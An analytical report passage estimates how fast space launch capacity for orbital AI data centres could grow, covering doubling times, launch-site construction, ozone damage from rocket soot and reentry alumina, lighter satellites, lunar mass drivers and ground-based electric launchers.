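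Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says growth reaches 13% a year by then in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but disputes that figure and expects at least 30%. At 13% a year, the economy doubles in 5.7 years; at 30%, it doubles in 2.6.

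Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument is convincing when many people can learn the remaining task. It is less convincing for launches, which may be limited by the need for a safety official's approval or a neighbouring country's consent, neither of which retrained workers can supply.

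Robots may also lag behind software. In a worked example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers automate cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The order is plausible, but the dates aren't, because the example starts with less computing power than one modern AI chip supplies in a year and increases it by only about 20% annually. The paper's assumption about physical work is more worrying, because it implies that matching one full-time worker would take about 17 current chips, or roughly $900,000 of data centre equipment at the prices in the first post of the series. At that cost, robots would spread slowly until computing became cheaper.

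Parts are another possible bottleneck. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5–3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible. They assume that people, not AI, would manage the expansion. Forethought thinks chip shortages may limit orbital computing more than launch shortages do.

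*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation among nine counterarguments to explosive growth. Binder accepts that rules will slow automation but doubts they can stop it, because robot factories could move to any country that allowed them. A launch industry is easier to control because it needs large coastal sites that are easy to spot in satellite images, and only one company currently has a rocket of this kind. Other governments also have a stronger reason to object, since exhaust from one country's rockets can thin the ozone layer over every country.

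The slow forecasts depend mostly on automation remaining incomplete. If machines could do every task in mining, construction and manufacturing, yearly doubling would be plausible after a few years of preparation. But the launch industry could grow quickly even if the wider economy didn't.

### A small industry can outgrow the economy

At $100 per kilogram, launching a million tonnes a year would cost $100 billion, about 0.1% of global economic output. An industry that small can expand by taking workers and materials from other industries. Denain and Rivière report that US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank production 4.5-fold. At those rates, which were achieved with human workers, production doubles every eight months for planes and every five and a half months for tanks.

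The cargo would be harder to pay for. Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year, or about one million tonnes of satellites, would therefore require about $2.6 trillion of hardware annually. Filling 150 million tonnes of launch capacity with similar satellites would cost $384 trillion a year, more than three times the world's current output. AI-driven growth would thus matter most in expanding from one million tonnes a year to 150 million.

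### Eight doublings, then seven more

The number of doublings needed is:

doublings = log₂(target / starting mass)

Jonathan's Space Pages gives a figure of 3,194 tonnes for 2025. Growing from there to a million tonnes a year takes 8.3 doublings, and growing to 150 million takes 15.5. Starting from BryceTech's lower estimate for 2025, it takes 8.5 doublings to reach a million tonnes and 15.8 to reach 150 million.

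| Doubling time | Years to reach 1 million tonnes a year | Years to reach 150 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (growth from 2024 to 2025) | 25 | 47 |
| 2 years | 16.6 | 31 |
| 1 year | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 7.8 |

The top row uses the 2,539 tonnes that Jonathan's Space Pages recorded for 2024, which makes growth in 2025 about 26%. SpaceX has done better over a longer period. Falcon 9 went from about 25 flights in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling every 22 months. (Forethought describes these figures as rockets produced, but they are flights, and most used an old booster.)

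Even Forethought's slow scenario requires launched mass to double about every 13 months from 2025 to 2031. Its fast scenario requires a doubling every four months until 2028, matching the most optimistic figure in the series on automated growth. A new rocket can make growth this fast possible for a short time, because each Starship carries roughly nine times as much as a typical Falcon 9. That gain happens only once, so launching more mass afterwards mostly requires more flights.

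If the mass launched each year kept doubling every three years until 2030 and then began doubling annually, it would reach a million tonnes around 2037 and 150 million tonnes around 2044.

Launch sites may not keep up with the faster schedules. To keep growing without a pause, an operator must have enough capacity under construction to cover all the growth expected before it opens:

capacity under construction / existing capacity = 2^(construction time / doubling time) − 1

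SpaceX expects to need about two years to open its Louisiana site. If every site took that long, doubling launch capacity every year would require SpaceX to always have three times its existing capacity under construction. Doubling every six months would require 15 times. If robots cut construction time to six months, doubling at that faster rate would require only as much capacity under construction as SpaceX already had, so faster construction would matter more than cheaper construction.

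### How fast growth hides damage

Particles stay in the stratosphere for years, so the damage at any moment comes partly from earlier launches, when the launch rate was lower. The following estimate of that delay is this report's own calculation.

Let E be the mass of particles that rockets emit each year, L the particles' average lifetime, and B the mass aloft. Rockets add to B while particles steadily leave:

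dB/dt = E − B/L

As before, constant emissions lead to a steady level of E × L. If emissions grow at a steady rate g, B soon grows at the same rate, so dB/dt equals gB. Substituting that into the equation gives:

B = E / (g + 1/L)

Dividing this by E × L gives the share of the eventual burden that is already present:

share present = 1 / (1 + gL)

With yearly doubling, g is ln 2, or 0.69 per year. With a three-year lifetime, the share is 1 / (1 + 2.08), or 32%. Even if the launch rate then stayed constant, the mass of particles aloft would roughly triple over the following years.

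Suppose a government stops growth in launches once it sees a certain amount of damage, and that damage is proportional to the amount of particles aloft. By the time the damage appears, the launch rate will already be higher than the constant rate that would eventually cause the same damage. The table shows the size of this excess, with and without an extra year to measure the damage and agree on a response.

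| Doubling time | Share of eventual burden present | Launch rate as a multiple of the intended limit | Multiple after one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 32% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 19% | 5.2 | 21 |

With the soot emissions assumed in the Goddard study, lifting about 210,000 tonnes a year would eventually reduce global ozone by 1%. If launches doubled every year, the loss would reach 1% only when rockets were lifting about 650,000 tonnes a year. Holding launches at that rate would eventually triple the loss. To keep the loss at 1%, operators would have to cut launches by two thirds immediately, after customers and investors had come to rely on them.

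Satellites burning up on reentry would give even less warning. If satellites last five years and launches double annually, satellites would be reentering at one thirty-second of the current launch rate. If the alumina they release stays in the air for about three years, the amount present would be only about 1% of what the current launch rate would eventually sustain. If launches doubled every six months, it would be about 0.02%.

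The formula is simplified: particles don't all have the same lifetime, and ozone may not respond in proportion to their amount. Different lifetimes change the numbers but not the basic problem. Regulators could avoid most of the delay by limiting emissions, because they can calculate E × L without waiting for the particles to build up, but they would need reliable measurements of what each flight emits.

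Growth affects safety records in a similar way. When flights double every year, all the flights ever made equal only about 1.4 years of flying at the current rate. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur no more than once a year would take three years of flying at that rate without a failure. An operator growing this fast could never catch up unless its rockets were already more reliable than the standard required.

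### Lighter cargo

Making each satellite lighter is the simplest way to reduce launch mass. Forethought's slow scenario uses 1,095 flights to put 4 gigawatts in orbit, or 41 kg per kilowatt at 150 tonnes per flight. SpaceX's target is 10 kg per kilowatt. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take 6,667 reference flights at SpaceX's target and about 27,000 at 41 kg per kilowatt.

Forethought estimates that solar panels like those on the newest Starlink design would weigh 17.6 kg per kilowatt of continuous power, and that stripped-down panels would weigh 8.4 kg. Its lightest radiator adds 2.8 kg, bringing the lightest total to 11.2 kg. This exceeds SpaceX's target even before counting the chips, partly because Forethought assumes panels 50% larger to allow for five years of wear. More durable solar cells would reduce this extra weight. If AI-designed satellites weighed half as much per kilowatt,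 the effect would be the same as doubling launch capacity, but without any extra exhaust.

### Building with material from the Moon

Another option is to make the heaviest parts on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, an electric track that accelerates cargo with magnets. Arnold, Bowen and colleagues worked out the engineering at a NASA summer study in 1977 (*Mass Drivers III*). Musk revived the idea in February 2026 as a way to launch AI satellites, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Here's how Elon Musk's giant moon cannon would actually work*.

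*How to build a lunar mass driver* (Handmer, 2026) compares a mass driver on the Moon with launching everything from Earth. Handmer, an engineer who runs a synthetic fuel company, assumes that one Starship can carry 15 megawatts of solar-powered hardware. Adding a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year would then take 67,000 launches, or one every eight minutes. If each pad could launch hourly, seven or eight pads, about ten boosters and a few hundred upper stages would be enough. The fuel for a year of launches would equal less than a week of the world's oil use.

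Handmer concludes that cheap launches leave little reason to build on the Moon. Even at $500 per kilogram, launch would be only 5% of the cost of deploying a satellite. A lunar launcher would make sense only if a shortage of launch capacity on Earth pushed prices back up, perhaps to the Space Shuttle's $50,000 per kilogram.

That shortage could come sooner than Handmer suggests. If each tower launched once every 9.6 hours, the rate needed for Louisiana's planned traffic, 67,000 launches a year would require 73 towers instead of eight. Handmer mentions the upper atmosphere only briefly, but under the Goddard assumptions, those flights would emit nearly 50 times the soot needed to remove 1% of the world's ozone. If governments capped launches to protect the ozone layer, cargo from the Moon would become much more valuable.

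A summary of *How to build a lunar mass driver* describes a few dozen mass drivers that together launch 10 million tonnes a year in 200 kg loads, or about 1.6 loads a second across the fleet. Each kilogram leaves at 1.6 km per second with 0.36 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, whereas the methane in a reference flight contains about 93 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of cargo. But 1.6 km per second is barely enough to orbit the Moon, so the cargo would need its own thrusters to go farther.

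Green Launch's *Infrastructure mass on the moon* lists masses of 333 to 3,130 tonnes for lunar mass drivers designed in 1977 and 1992, though Green Launch sells a competing technology and so has a reason to emphasise the weight. Miller (2023) designed the power, cooling and communications for a mass driver that would send 100,000 tonnes of lunar material to low Earth orbit over 20 years. That averages 5,000 tonnes a year, about as much as 33 reference flights could lift.

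Making useful products on the Moon would be harder than launching them. Moon rock contains nearly every metal, but they are mixed together in forms that take a lot of energy to separate. A small "seed" factory could start by making the simplest parts and use some of its output to expand. If 1,000 tonnes of equipment doubled every year, it would reach about a million tonnes in ten years, or in 20 years if it doubled every two. Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes the whole range of US industry, so a lunar factory would probably grow more slowly at first.

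The factory would also have to import very little from Earth. Suppose landing 100 tonnes on the Moon takes a dozen Starship launches, including the tankers. Each tonne landed then uses as much launch capacity as 18 tonnes sent to low Earth orbit. If parts landed from Earth made up more than about 6% of the lunar industry's output by mass, supplying them would take more launches than sending the finished products up directly. Sending chips straight to orbit and joining them to lunar-made panels there would avoid much of this problem, as would making oxygen on the Moon for the tankers.

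### Launching from Earth without rockets

Electric launchers on Earth face greater difficulties. Space Settlement Progress' *The economic benefits of the Variable-Pitch Screw Launch system* explains that the cost of an ordinary mass driver rises with the cube of its launch speed, so one that reaches 8 km per second would cost about 125 times as much as one that reaches 1.6 km per second. The variable-pitch screw launcher, which exists only as a design, would avoid much of the expensive electronics by storing energy in long spinning screws and transferring it magnetically to the cargo.

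The track would also be very long. Reaching 8 km per second at 100 times the acceleration of gravity takes 33 km, and few satellites could survive that acceleration without much stronger structures. At three times gravity, which healthy passengers can tolerate, the track would be nearly 1,100 km long.

An electric launcher would avoid most of the soot and water vapour from rocket exhaust. But unless the track ended above most of the atmosphere, cargo leaving it at orbital speed would heat the air and form nitrogen oxides, as returning spacecraft do. The satellites it launched would still leave alumina behind if they burned up on re-entry.
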